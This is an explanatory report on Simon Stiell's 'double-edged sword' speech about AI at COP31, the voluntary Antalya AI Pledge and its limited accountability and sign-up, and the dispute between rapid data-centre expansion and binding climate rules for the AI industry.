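# The UN climate chief's "double-edged sword" speech on AI at COP31 and the dispute over AI's climate costs and benefits

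## What Simon Stiell said at COP31

On 16 November 2026, Simon Stiell, the United Nations' top climate official, told the artificial intelligence (AI) industry to cut the energy use and emissions of its data centres, invest in renewable power and make sure developing countries share in the technology's benefits. He was speaking at the High-Level Green Digital Action Roundtable on AI at the COP31 climate summit in Antalya, Türkiye. He said AI and other frontier technologies "are a double-edged sword".

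Stiell spoke at the launch of the Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge, a voluntary initiative by the Turkish hosts and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies. Türkiye's industry and technology minister, Mehmet Fatih Kacır, also addressed the panel. According to eNCA's *UN climate chief warns of AI 'double-edged sword' at COP31* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, he set out much the same two tasks as Stiell, which were to reduce AI's environmental footprint and to use AI to modernise industry and save energy. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy secretary-general, told AFP he hoped more countries and companies would sign the pledge.

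### The summit and the limits of Stiell's office

COP31 was the 31st Conference of the Parties to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a treaty from 1992. The Parties are the states that have joined the treaty, which include nearly every country, and they meet each year to negotiate over global warming. Stiell measured the AI companies against the goals of the Paris Agreement, which the Parties adopted in 2015 and which aims to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue a limit of 1.5°C.

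One country normally hosts a COP and chairs its negotiations, but Türkiye and Australia had both bid to host COP31. As a compromise, Türkiye held the presidency in Antalya and Australia led the negotiations. Stiell spoke on the first day of the second week, while ministers were still arriving. That evening Australia circulated a first draft of the "cover decision", the summit's overarching political text. Global Issues' *COP31 enters decisive week as climate talks face political test* (2026) described countries as divided over finance and fossil fuels, and even over whether to have a cover decision.

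The roundtable was part of the summit's Action Agenda, a track for initiatives by governments, companies and others that is separate from those negotiations. Türkiye had put AI and data centres on this agenda and set aside 16 November as a themed day for science, industry and technology, according to *Data centres and AI at COP31* (2026), a pre-summit briefing by the campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels. A speech on this track can draw attention and signatures but creates no obligation under the treaty.

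Stiell cannot create one either. A former environment minister of Grenada, he is executive secretary of the UNFCCC and runs its secretariat, UN Climate Change, which organises the talks and supports the countries in them. He has no vote and no authority over any company. At a press conference three days after the AI speech, transcribed in UNFCCC's *These are crucial days ahead for climate cooperation* (2026), he said that almost 200 Parties "own this process", under the guidance of each year's presidency. The Parties need consensus, and Stiell acknowledged on 3 December that the cover decision had fallen for lack of it, in UNFCCC's *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (2026). When he tells the AI industry that it "must" do something, he is therefore urging it to act, and any compulsion would have to come from national governments.

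COP30, held in Belém, Brazil, in 2025, was the first of these summits to make AI a formal theme, according to the energy news site Reccessary. Both Stiell and the Brazilian presidency spoke there of AI's importance for addressing climate change. In September 2026 Türkiye, the COP31 host, announced that the summit would have to discuss AI's growing energy consumption openly, as CNA's *COP31 host says AI climate footprint to be a summit priority* (2026) reported.

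### What a data centre does, and the units

A data centre is a building full of computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. For AI, these computers do two jobs, training and inference. Training produces a model. Thousands of chips run for weeks or months, processing huge amounts of text, images or other data and adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inference is the use of the finished model, and every question or task requires a new calculation. A single answer uses very little electricity compared with a training run, but millions of people use a popular model around the clock, so the total can become large. Both jobs turn electricity into heat, so the building needs cooling, and many cooling systems consume water.

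Engineers describe the size of a data centre in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts, the rate at which it can draw electricity at any moment. Electricity use over time is measured in units such as the terawatt-hour (TWh), which is a billion of the kilowatt-hours shown on a household bill. A data centre that draws 100 MW through all 8,760 hours of a year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours, a little under 0.9 TWh.

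How much carbon dioxide (CO2) that electricity use causes depends on how the power is generated. An efficient gas plant emits roughly 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, so on gas alone the same data centre would account for some 350,000 tonnes a year. On coal the figure would more than double. On wind or solar power it would be close to zero, excluding emissions from building the equipment. Stiell made demands about both the amount of electricity the industry uses and the carbon emitted per unit of it.

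### The argument of the speech

Stiell spoke of a moment of "great potential and great peril" and concluded that AI's benefits must outweigh its growing costs. Almost anyone in the industry could accept that rule on its own. Many supporters of rapid AI growth already argue that the technology will prevent more emissions than it causes, by running power grids and factories better or by speeding up research. If the only test is whether the benefits eventually exceed the costs, a company can promise a large benefit in the 2030s and keep building.

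He ended that reply with a second argument, that people cannot be expected to put up with higher bills, more pollution and deeper inequality today because of promises about a better future. IANS's *UN climate chief urges shift to renewable energy* (2026), a report by an Indian news agency, quotes him applying the point to carbon: "Claims about future emissions savings cannot excuse rising pollution now".

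Stiell's argument is better read as one about risk and fairness than as a claim about the final carbon account. As arithmetic it is open to challenge, because CO2 accumulates in the atmosphere and long-run warming depends mostly on the total that humanity emits. If AI avoided far more CO2 in 2040 than its data centres add in 2026, that total would end up lower. But the 2026 emissions are certain, while the 2040 savings are a forecast, often made by the firms that want to build the data centres. Timing also matters for the damage along the way. UNFCCC's *Transcript of remarks made by UN Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026) records Guterres telling leaders in Antalya five days earlier that warming will now inevitably pass 1.5°C, and that the height and length of the overshoot are still open. Extra emissions in the next few years push towards a higher or longer overshoot, even if someone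 later makes up for them. And the people who pay the bills today may not be the ones who enjoy the savings.

Stiell said companies should set credible climate targets, improve their energy efficiency, disclose how much energy and water they use, and give the communities around their sites a real say in decisions. Data centres should run on renewable energy, and new clean generation should be added as their demand grows. The generation needs to be new because if a data centre buys the output of a wind farm that was already supplying a town, the town has to get its power from somewhere else, quite possibly from a gas plant. Total emissions then rise, even though the data centre can report that it runs on clean power. Stiell also wanted the companies to do this without passing the cost to households or other parts of the economy.

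According to IANS, Stiell said that efficiency gains must lead to lower overall emissions and must not simply let the industry expand its energy use. Better chips and cooling reduce the electricity used per calculation, but total use still rises if the number of calculations grows faster than efficiency improves. St. John (2026), in *AI companies should release environmental impact, commit to clean energy*, cited a UN report that projects AI's energy use will double in four years. If it does, the industry will meet Stiell's condition only if the carbon emitted per unit of electricity falls by more than half.

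Stiell was most pointed about gas. Some developers now build gas-fired plants at their own sites because they cannot get a grid connection fast enough. He said that leaving the grid "does not take their emissions out of the atmosphere".

Stiell appealed to the self-interest of chief executives and boards. He said they should align their business and investment plans with the world's agreed climate goals, because unchecked warming would threaten the economies that technology companies depend on. This argument is sound enough for the industry as a whole, but it gives a single company much less reason to act. A firm that delays a data centre to wait for clean power bears the whole cost of the delay, while the benefit to the climate is spread across the world and its competitors keep building. Problems like this usually call for a rule that applies to everyone, and Stiell's next argument was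 about rules.

"AI companies' licence to operate is already on thin ice," Stiell said, using a business term for the public tolerance a company needs to keep getting planning consent, grid connections and a friendly hearing from politicians. BusinessGreen's *COP31* (2026) also quoted his warning that "under that thin ice lie some potentially very deep regulatory waters". He mentioned communities that already resist data centres over water supplies, electricity bills and environmental damage. He also raised concerns that have little to do with carbon, including disinformation, the undermining of science and the concentration of wealth, any of which could make the public lose trust in the industry.

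Some communities do oppose data centres. Beyond Fossil Fuels had announced that local communities in many European countries would protest on 6 and 7 November to demand an immediate moratorium on large data centres in Europe. It is uncertain whether such protests will lead to legislation. Stiell warned that political shifts could bring tougher regulation, but he was predicting what others might do, as he had no power to impose it himself.

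Stiell's last theme was developing countries. He said that the move to clean energy "already risks moving at two speeds" and that AI must help close the gap. AI could just as easily widen the gap, since many poorer countries lack the finance, computing capacity and reliable data it needs. He asked for affordable, efficient tools designed around those countries' needs, which would give families earlier flood warnings, help farmers prepare for drought and let grids absorb more wind and solar power. His example was CLIMAID, the winner of UN Climate Change's own AI for Climate Action Award. Upendo Ernest Lyimo of Tanzania built it to assess climate risks and plan adaptation using AI, satellite information and local data.

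Making this case from the Action Agenda stage was somewhat awkward. Stiell had to concede during the same summit that many developing countries had struggled to engage with the Action Agenda, according to Eco-Business' *Developing countries 'missing out' on COP31’s climate delivery push*.

Stiell supports AI, but with conditions. He gave out a prize for it and said the task was to "blunt their dangerous edges, sharpen their catalytic ones". His demands, as IANS and AFP reported them, do not include the moratorium that the European protesters wanted. But a fast-growing industry would find his condition on total emissions very hard to meet, and his demands are much less comfortable for the companies than the phrase "double-edged sword" might suggest.

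### Guterres in June, and Stiell a year earlier

Stiell was partly repeating his superior, UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who had proposed an AI Environmental Transparency Initiative at London Climate Action Week on 23 June 2026. Under the initiative, AI companies would measure and disclose their carbon pollution and the water and land their operations use. "No more hidden costs," Guterres said, according to St. John's report for the Associated Press. Johnson (2026) reported in *UN secretary general urges AI giants to disclose environmental impact* that Guterres also asked the companies to commit to powering every data centre with renewable energy by 2030.

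Guterres and Stiell want broadly the same things, but Guterres's version is easier to check because it has a date and covers every data centre. IANS reported no deadline for Stiell's demands. Guterres's target is also far from present practice. St. John cited International Energy Agency figures showing that data centres worldwide get about 30% of their electricity from coal, 27% from renewables, 26% from natural gas and 15% from nuclear power. Just to eliminate coal and gas, companies would have to replace more than half of their supply within four years while their total demand grew. A strict reading of "renewable" would also exclude nuclear power, although nuclear plants emit almost no CO2 while running and Amazon and Google both have plans that involve them.

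Guterres has also praised AI's capacity to speed up climate solutions, so Stiell's mix of welcome and warning is the common position of the UN's leadership.

Stiell's view of what AI is good for has hardly changed. *UN climate chief calls for action on AI, energy and finance*, published by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, summarizes his remarks at Climate Week NYC in September 2025, shortly before COP30. He said that AI could improve planning, energy management and the mapping of climate risks if people used it wisely and not as a replacement for human skills. In Antalya fourteen months later, he still gave power grids and climate risks as examples, but he also told boards that their industry stood on thin ice.

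IANS reported that Stiell called the work by Türkiye and the ITU, launched in Antalya, an initial step in a longer process, and that he expected AI to be a central issue when Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

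## The Antalya AI Pledge: text, signatories and review

The Antalya AI Pledge is a short voluntary declaration that governments, companies and other organisations can sign. Türkiye released the text in October, about three weeks before Stiell spoke at the launch. It contains a preamble, four broad actions, and lists of extra commitments from which signatories may choose. Signatories promise to move in a certain direction, and each decides how far and how fast to go.

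The COP31 Presidency's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* is open to Parties, businesses, investors, research institutions, cities and civil society groups. Signatories declare a "shared ambition to make AI part of the climate solution". They also acknowledge AI's growing demand for electricity, water, land and critical materials, and cite an International Energy Agency figure that electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. That is the only statistic in the main text, and the pledge's four actions contain no target, baseline or deadline.

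### The four actions

The first action is to "power and build AI infrastructure and hardware sustainably". Signatories might do this by raising the share of data centres that run on zero- and low-emission energy, or by designing the buildings to use less energy and water. They might also integrate data centres into the electricity grid so that the extra demand can "be met sustainably", and allocate the cost of new infrastructure, such as transmission lines, "appropriately". The word "appropriately" doesn't specify who should pay, so a developer who thinks all electricity customers should share the cost of a new line can sign alongside a government that thinks the developer should pay for all of it.

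Emissions can also rise while the share of clean power grows. Suppose a company's data centres use 10 TWh a year and get 40% of it from low-emission sources, which leaves 6 TWh from fossil fuels. If its use doubles to 20 TWh while the clean share climbs to 60%, the fossil part grows to 8 TWh. The company would satisfy the pledge but use a third more fossil power than before, so it would not meet Stiell's condition that overall emissions must fall.

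Stiell and Guterres both called for renewable energy. The pledge uses the wider phrase "zero- and low-emission energy" without defining it. When the Parties used a similar phrase at COP28 in 2023, their examples included nuclear power and carbon capture as well as renewables, so a signatory could argue that a gas plant with carbon capture qualifies. Renewable energy appears only once in the main text, in a list of things that AI might help with, and fossil fuels do not appear at all. A company can therefore sign even if it builds an ordinary gas plant beside one of its data centres, the practice Stiell attacked most sharply.

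The second action is to "design, manage or procure AI responsibly across its lifecycle". The "or" allows organisations that build no AI, such as a ministry or university, to take part through what they buy. The examples are applying recognised environmental standards (including ITU guidelines), reusing or recycling old hardware, and disposing of electronic waste properly.

Under the third action, signatories "support assessment and reporting of the environmental impacts of AI systems". They can do this by promoting international cooperation on measurement, or by helping to share results and data "in accordance with national circumstances, and legislation". An AI company could promote cooperation without publishing how much electricity its own data centres use. Stiell wanted companies to disclose that figure, and Guterres had asked for it in June.

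This caution is partly excusable. The preamble acknowledges that common methods still have to be developed, and two companies are hard to compare if one counts only the training of its models and the other counts every query. But a company already knows from its electricity meters how much power each of its sites draws, and it could publish the totals while experts argue about how to divide them between AI and other computing.

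Under the fourth action, signatories would "mobilise" finance, technical help and support in kind for using AI on climate problems, above all in developing countries. This would include access to computing capacity, data and training. Some of the finance could be concessional, meaning on easier terms than a commercial lender would offer. Possible uses include monitoring emissions, managing power grids, farming, water supply and early warnings of disasters. The action specifies no sum and assigns no share to any donor.

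The pledge introduces the specifics of all four actions with "for example by", so every measure described above is an illustration. A signatory commits itself to the general heading of each action and may meet it in some other way. The wording is reasonable because the same four sentences have to suit a national government, a technology company and a small charity with no data centre to power. But it also means nobody can show that a signatory has broken the pledge by leaving out a particular measure.

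Under the preamble, the pledge's objectives "are voluntary and non-prescriptive, create no new obligations", and signatories are to pursue them in line with national circumstances, priorities and laws, "including on data sharing and disclosure". A signatory that does nothing has therefore broken no rule. Where a country's law lets data centre operators keep their energy use secret, the pledge does not require them to disclose it. The word "commit" appears several times and may carry some political weight, since a minister who has signed can expect awkward questions at the next summit.

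### The optional commitments

The firmest wording is in an annex of boxes to tick. The COP31 Presidency's text refers each signatory to its "respective annex", and Annex A is for the Parties. Its boxes include these:

- **A1:** progressively request AI providers to disclose data on energy use and environmental impact, following recognised standards.
- **A2:** begin to compile and publish an inventory of the energy use and greenhouse gas emissions of information and communications technology, with the goal of including AI.
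- **B1:** progressively require AI infrastructure to run on zero- and low-emission energy.
- **B2:** progressively adopt guidelines or purchasing rules for data centres and AI hardware, covering matters such as efficiency, cooling, repair and recycling.
- **C1:** progressively train people to design and use sustainable AI.

B1 is by far the strongest. A government that wrote it into law would compel companies to change their power supply, which none of the four actions requires anyone to do. A2 would be the easiest to check, because a country either publishes an inventory or does not. A1 is weaker than it looks, because a company can refuse a request.

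All five contain the word "progressively" and none has a date. According to the introduction to the annex, governments that tick a box "indicate our interest and priorities", with a view to working the item into their policies or laws "as appropriate on a voluntary basis". A tick next to B1 therefore shows that a government is interested in requiring clean power at some point, but does not commit it to pass a law.

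Companies and other bodies outside government cannot use Annex A, whose items are mostly about what a state can ask or require of others. For signatories in general, ITU (2026) said in its launch press release that the extra commitments cover green data-centre requirements, AI skills and computing capacity. Training customers to use AI may be worthwhile and may help sales, but it does not reduce emissions from a company's data centres. Readers therefore need to see which commitments a company picked to know what it has promised.

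### The yearly stocktake

The pledge invites signatories to "take stock of collective progress" at every COP until 2030, starting with COP32 in 2027. If the 2030 summit counts, there will be four reviews. The work is to run through Green Digital Action, an ITU-convened initiative, and the UNFCCC's Technology Mechanism, the bodies that help countries obtain and use climate technology. Signatories will use the process, which international AI summits are to support, to "review and showcase progress", share experience and identify suitable standards.

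A collective review can hide inaction by individual signatories. If ten of 90 signatories cut their emissions sharply and the other 80 did nothing, the group would still have made progress. The text does not require signatories to report individually, assign anyone to check such reports, or provide a way to remove a signatory that ignores the pledge. The stocktake also depends on the third action, under which sharing data is optional. Unless signatories volunteer comparable figures, the organisers at COP32 could present examples of good practice but will struggle to say whether total emissions rose or fell.

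Like the AI pledge, the Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own target and reviews progress collectively. But it also requires its Parties to report and has outside experts examine what they submit, which the AI pledge does not. A draft of 19 November for the summit's political text, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), counted 140 first reports under the agreement's transparency rules and 112 technical expert reviews.

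The ITU's press release describes the pledge in more flattering terms. It says signatories "commit to measurable actions" in line with international standards, and it describes yearly tracking at the COPs as "ensuring accountability and momentum". The first claim is true only in a limited sense. A company's share of clean power can be measured, but the pledge does not require the company to state its current share or its target. The second claim goes entirely beyond the pledge's text.

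The ITU could still publish every signatory's chosen commitments, ask for figures each year and list those who send none, since nothing in the pledge forbids this. Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, said the real test would be implementation, and the agency committed itself to tracking progress and holding participants accountable, according to UN News' *COP31 Enters Decisive Week* (2026), which the news site allAfrica republished. The signatories have not agreed to any penalty. Before the launch, the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, noted in *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026) that the pledge lacks accountability mechanisms.

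### Who signed

Kacır, the Turkish industry minister, announced at the roundtable that the pledge had drawn 80 endorsements and 271 concrete commitments by that morning, according to the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı. Endorsements had grown to 90 at the launch, according to bdnews24.com's *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026). Nine were from countries, and much of the rest were from private companies, think tanks and non-governmental organisations.

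The 271 commitments are probably items that signatories selected in the annexes, because that is where they make their choices and the total averages a little over three per endorser. If so, the total is a poor measure of the effect on the climate, because a government's interest in requiring clean power for every data centre would count as one commitment, and so would a plan to run training courses.

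The nine countries that signed the pledge are a small fraction of the UNFCCC's Parties. They include South Korea, a significant user of AI, and the others are small countries, according to bdnews24.com. China, the European Union and the United States did not sign, and the US stayed away from the whole summit. President Donald Trump has withdrawn the US from the UN climate process and supports rapid AI expansion and continued use of fossil fuels.

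Few governments signed the pledge, although vague wording is supposed to make signing easier. Another voluntary initiative at the summit had a firmer text and drew far more support. Around 80 nations backed a global target of meeting 35% of final energy consumption with electricity by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31: Key outcomes agreed at the UN climate talks in Antalya* (2026). Electrification was a main theme of the Turkish presidency and is more familiar to energy ministries, which may explain part of the gap. Some governments may also have been unwilling to sign anything that could appear to restrain an industry they are competing to attract.

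Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing group, was the only big technology company that had signed. Meta, Microsoft and Google, which operate data centres around the world, had not signed, and neither had the chipmaker Nvidia. None of the four responded to requests for comment. The specialist AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic had not signed either.

Amazon declined to comment on the pledge but mentioned its own targets, which are to cut the carbon intensity of its electricity by 65% between 2019 and 2030 and to reach net-zero emissions by 2040. These are more specific than anything a signatory of the pledge has to promise, as they have numbers, a baseline and dates. But the carbon intensity target shares one of the pledge's weaknesses, because Amazon could meet it while its emissions from electricity rose. Carbon intensity is the amount of CO2 emitted per unit of electricity,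 and a 65% cut leaves 35% of the original amount. If Amazon used three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2019, its emissions from electricity would be about 5% higher.

A business association that endorses the pledge does so only on its own behalf, not for its members. The World Business Council for Sustainable Development, for instance, has Amazon, Google and Meta among its members. An association's endorsement does not mean its members have chosen any commitments, and the pledge would not create obligations for them even if they had signed it themselves.

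The absences matter because the value of the first action depends on whether the signatories own data centres. A think tank can endorse cleaner power but have no servers to switch over. Most of the companies that Stiell was addressing have not yet joined. The ITU told reporters that it was in contact with the major technology companies and would keep the pledge open for signature until COP32, so more of them may have signed by the first stocktake.

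### The case its backers make

Murat Kurum, the Turkish minister who presided over COP31, presented the pledge as part of a wider effort to modernise industry. "Industry and technology must be part of the climate solution," he said in the ITU's press release. He took AI's rapid growth as given and said countries needed to ensure that it "is powered and deployed responsibly". He said Türkiye was bringing governments, businesses and innovators together to commit to practical uses of technology for their climate plans.

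Kacır put more weight on fairness between countries. According to Anadolu Ajansı, he argued that every country should be able to develop and use AI according to its own needs and development priorities, and that its future should not be left to the natural course of technological progress alone. On this view, the loose wording is a merit because governments and companies differ widely in what they can do, and a framework that takes account of their circumstances lets each advance the same priorities through commitments it can keep.

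He also described Türkiye's own plans. Its AI action plan, which President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan presented in June, aims for at least 1 gigawatt of data centre capacity by 2030 and at least $10 billion of investment, mostly from the private sector. The government wants at least 60% of the electricity to come from low-carbon sources through long-term purchase agreements.

Unlike the pledge, this sets a real target, but Türkiye would still be adding emissions while meeting its "low-emission" goal. Data centres drawing a full gigawatt all year would use about 8.8 TWh. If efficient gas plants supplied 40% of that, they would emit roughly 1.4 million tonnes of CO2 a year. Actual use would be lower, because data centres do not run at full capacity all the time.

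Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the ITU's secretary-general, called AI "a powerful tool for tackling the climate crisis" that people must use responsibly. She said the pledge would spur international action towards AI that benefits everyone, especially the countries most vulnerable to climate change. Lamanauskas warned that some technology companies' emissions had risen by 50% in recent years, and called the growth a challenge "that we need to rein in".

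The backers of the Antalya pledge could have made more of its speed. A UNFCCC decision has to wait for consensus, whereas a voluntary text can be ready within months and companies can sign it immediately. For a technology growing this fast, an early, imperfect agreement might be worth more than a strict one in 2032. The argument would be much stronger if the companies with the largest data centres had signed.

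### Other AI initiatives at the summit

The COP31 presidency launched the pledge as part of a package that also included an AI-Enabled Cleantech Initiative. THISDAYLIVE's *COP31 Launches AI Pledge, Green Industrialisation Drive to Advance Climate Action* (2026), a Nigerian newspaper report, described the initiative as an effort to move promising inventions from pilot projects into wide commercial use. An AI system may cut one factory's energy use in a trial and then spread no further, because every other factory needs its own sensors, its own data and someone willing to pay for them. Kurum said AI and clean technologies could let manufacturers and farmers keep growing without using correspondingly more energy and materials, but that will depend on the technologies spreading beyond pilot projects.

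The presidency and the ITU, working with the UNFCCC and UN-Habitat, the UN's agency for cities, issued a separate call to action on cities. It promotes AI alongside networks of connected sensors and "digital twins", which are computer models of real places or systems, kept up to date with live data. A city could use one to test how a new drainage system would cope with a storm before building it. Like the pledge, the call is voluntary, and it invites governments, cities, companies and universities to support wider use of these tools.

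### AI in the negotiated outcome

None of these initiatives is part of what countries negotiated. The most prominent place to mention AI in a negotiated text would have been the failed cover decision, known as the Antalya Pact. Carbon Brief reported that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected a version that lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) mainly blames the EU. It was written for the Third World Network, which follows the talks from the perspective of developing countries.

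AI was not prominent in the drafts either. The first, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), is dated 16 November, the day of the AI roundtable. It opens with 28 paragraphs on national climate plans, finance, warming beyond 1.5°C and the damage from climate change, none of which mention AI. The first 13 paragraphs of the UNFCCC draft from three days later do not mention it either. Later paragraphs may have mentioned AI, but the text was not adopted.

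The Parties adopted seven decisions on technology. If the formal outcome mentions AI, it is most likely in these decisions, because the Technology Mechanism already runs an initiative called AI for Climate Action, which earlier COP decisions cover. But Chatterjee and Kung considered the most significant of the seven to be an administrative decision on which institution will host the Climate Technology Centre. Carbon Brief's guide to the summit has 30 topic headings, none of them on AI. Any mention of AI in the adopted decisions is therefore unlikely to be major.

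Backers of the pledge would have had trouble getting it into the cover decision even if they had tried. Chatterjee and Kung cite unnamed sources who say some developing countries told the Australian negotiators that they could not join a consensus on a text containing any voluntary initiatives. These countries were objecting to a roadmap for moving away from fossil fuels, which Brazil had started as COP30 host. The AI pledge is also a voluntary initiative of a COP presidency, so the same objection would have applied to it.

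## The case for rapid expansion and the case for binding rules

The UN's leaders and the pledge's backers assume AI will keep growing and ask the industry to make that growth cleaner. The US administration and much of the AI industry instead want to build data centres as fast as possible, with whatever power is available. A loose alliance of environmental and digital-rights groups wants governments to impose legal limits, and some of its members want construction to stop.

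### Build now

The White House set out the American position in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. It describes AI as a race, mainly against China, in which the country with the largest AI industry will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. The plan identifies electricity as the weak point because American generating capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid. It proposes keeping existing power stations from closing early, shortening environmental reviews and giving priority in grid connections to "dispatchable" plants, which can increase output whenever customers need power. The plan also promises to "reject radical climate dogma and bureaucratic red tape".

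On the same day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and for the gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal plants that supply them. He also revoked an order Joe Biden had signed six months earlier that required companies building AI data centres on federal land to add new clean power. According to Webber's (2026) Associated Press report, *Big tech was embracing clean energy and turning a corner*, Trump has also cancelled grants and permits for wind and solar projects, joined Congress in ending tax credits for them, and told several coal plants due for retirement to keep running. He calls climate change a "hoax" and argues that green energy is unreliable, expensive and a threat to national energy independence.

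A government can support rapid expansion without believing that AI will help the climate. If AI brings new medicines, faster growth and a military advantage, each year of delay postpones those benefits, and a rival that does not wait will gain them first. A government that reasons this way could accept the highest estimate of data-centre emissions and still want to build more data centres.

The companies also cite international competition. In October 2025, OpenAI urged the White House's science office to aim to add 100 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity a year. By its count, China had added 429 GW in 2024 and the US 51 GW. Josh Parker, Nvidia's sustainability chief, told the Associated Press that curtailing energy development could make the US fall behind on AI, and asked for "an all-of-the-above approach to energy".

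The Chinese figure supports the case for speed but not the case against renewables, since solar and wind made up more than four-fifths of the capacity China added that year. A gigawatt of solar panels produces much less electricity over a year than a gigawatt of gas plant, but a government that wanted the most new power in the shortest time would not normally cancel wind and solar projects. Many corporate customers have told Washington something similar. Rich Powell, who runs the Clean Energy Buyers Association, said his group had been "very, very clear" that all technologies should compete on a level playing field, and that present policy puts affordability and reliability at risk. The administration's policy is therefore not "all of the above", although the administration and supporters of that approach often sound alike.

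The administration's best answer is that data centres need firm power, meaning power available at every hour, which solar farms don't provide on their own. Gas is a proven way to supply it. How far and how soon batteries, geothermal and nuclear plants can replace gas depends on engineering and cost.

The industry also says that AI will repair the damage. In *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (Borenstein and McDermott, 2026), Caleb Max, president of the National Artificial Intelligence Association, predicts that AI will solve data centres' energy problems and "unlock numerous currently unknown advances" that address climate change. He respects people's concerns about energy and water but thinks the fears "may be overblown". Parker expects AI to reduce electricity use eventually, because it is more efficient than traditional computing. Max's prediction is more a statement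 of faith than an argument, because nobody can check a forecast about unknown advances. A more modest version of this claim has support outside the industry. Al Gore, the former US vice-president and climate campaigner, insists that data centres must run on carbon-free power, but he is less worried about AI's emissions than many others are, partly because of the economist Nicholas Stern's estimate of what AI could save.

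### Companies with climate targets and companies without

Several of the biggest data centre builders set climate targets years before the AI boom. Webber compares those targets with the companies' sustainability reports, which show that total emissions rose over roughly the first five years of the targets.

| Company | Rise in total emissions | What it says about its target in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
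| Google | nearly 50% | Calls its 2030 goals for clean power and net-zero emissions a "moonshot" |
| Amazon | 33% | Keeps its goal of net-zero emissions by 2040 |
| Microsoft | more than 23% | Still aims to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030, "a marathon, not a sprint" |
| Meta | more than 60% | Is reconsidering its 2030 goal |

Four days after Stiell's speech, Barrett (2026) reported the news about Meta in *Meta rethinks its 2030 climate goal as AI emissions soar*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, says he is "confident in our ability" to meet the company's goal by investing in nuclear, solar and hydropower.

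Jay Dietrich of the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, expects many operators to give themselves more time to meet their climate targets. He thinks the largest companies can afford enough renewable energy and offsets (payments for emissions reductions elsewhere) to meet carbon-neutral goals even while their emissions rise. In Wisconsin, two new gas plants will help power a Microsoft data centre, and the company will invest in solar power elsewhere in the state to compensate.

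Targets still matter, because they give shareholders, staff and journalists something to hold a company to. Some Amazon shareholders are pressing the company over the environmental impact of its data centres and the opposition they provoke, according to *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants*. When OpenAI wrote to the White House, neither it nor Elon Musk's xAI had published a company-wide emissions target. xAI used its own gas turbines to help power its first large site, in Memphis. A company without a target breaks no promise if its emissions double, and it avoids the cost of meeting a target while competing with companies that have one.

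One weakness of the plan to build now and clean up later is how long the equipment lasts. Webber reports that the owner of a new gas plant needs about 30 years to recover the investment. A 1 GW plant that runs at 60% of capacity and emits 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour would emit about 2.1 million tonnes a year. That adds up to about 10 million tonnes if the plant closes after five years, but 63 million if it runs for 30. Cheap clean power in the 2030s would not necessarily shut it, because the owner will already have paid for construction and will only have to cover fuel and upkeep. Some of the new gas plants will replace dirtier coal plants, which counts in their favour. But Julie McNamara of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says companies are building the plants for data centres "only because of these data centers".

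### What the critics say about the pledge

Beyond Fossil Fuels attacked the pledge on the day of its launch. Its corporate campaigner, Jill McArdle, told AFP that the pledge was a "distraction" whose "promises are vague". She said it "risks giving Big Tech a green stamp" without making the companies deal with the real climate impact of their infrastructure, eNCA reported. The group also said the pledge lacks adequate safeguards on data centres' energy use and dependence on fossil fuels, according to Haberler's *Beyond Fossil Fuels, Antalya Yapay Zeka Taahhüdü'nde yeterli güvence görmüyor* (2026), a Turkish news report. Three weeks earlier, in its October briefing, the group had welcomed the release of the pledge as a clear sign of how high a priority the unchecked growth of data centres had become.

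McArdle is right that the promises are vague. The green stamp would become a problem if Google and Meta signed the pledge before COP32 and changed nothing, but they have not joined and so cannot advertise it yet. Her claim that the pledge is a "distraction" is harder to establish, because it implies that governments would otherwise be doing something stricter. AFP's report does not quote her naming any law that a government has shelved in favour of the pledge.

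Some time before the summit, she said in Digital Defenders Partnership's *DDP urges policymakers and leaders to acknowledge AI’s environmental harms* that AI "can never be a 'climate solution'" if it runs on fossil fuels and helps companies extract oil and gas, and that data centres must run on "new and additional renewable energy". Stiell also asked for new clean generation, but her point about oil and gas goes further than his demands on data centres. An oil company could use AI on a wholly solar-powered server to find another oilfield, and the pledge's four actions would not address that.

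In its review of the summit, Beyond Fossil Fuels, which campaigns to end fossil fuel use, makes a similar criticism of the target to meet 35% of energy demand with electricity. The pledge does not explicitly require the electricity to come from renewables, or require electrification to replace fossil fuels. The group thinks gas companies could use both electrification and the AI boom to justify new power plants.

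The World Resources Institute is friendlier. Evan Tachovsky, its chief data and AI officer, said the pledge "sets the right direction of travel" but lacks the accountability mechanisms to change what countries and companies do. He called the pledge's support for AI in developing countries noteworthy "if backed with real funds". He also said it contains no commitment to involve communities in decisions about data centres that affect them, and no safeguards for water and air quality.

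The COP31 Presidency's text mostly supports his point. The first action does mention "energy and water efficiency" and efficient cooling. But, as with electricity, better efficiency does not limit total use, and in a dry district even an efficient data centre may take too much water from the local river. The four actions mention neither air quality nor the people who live near the sites, although gas turbines and diesel backup generators emit nitrogen oxides that those people breathe.

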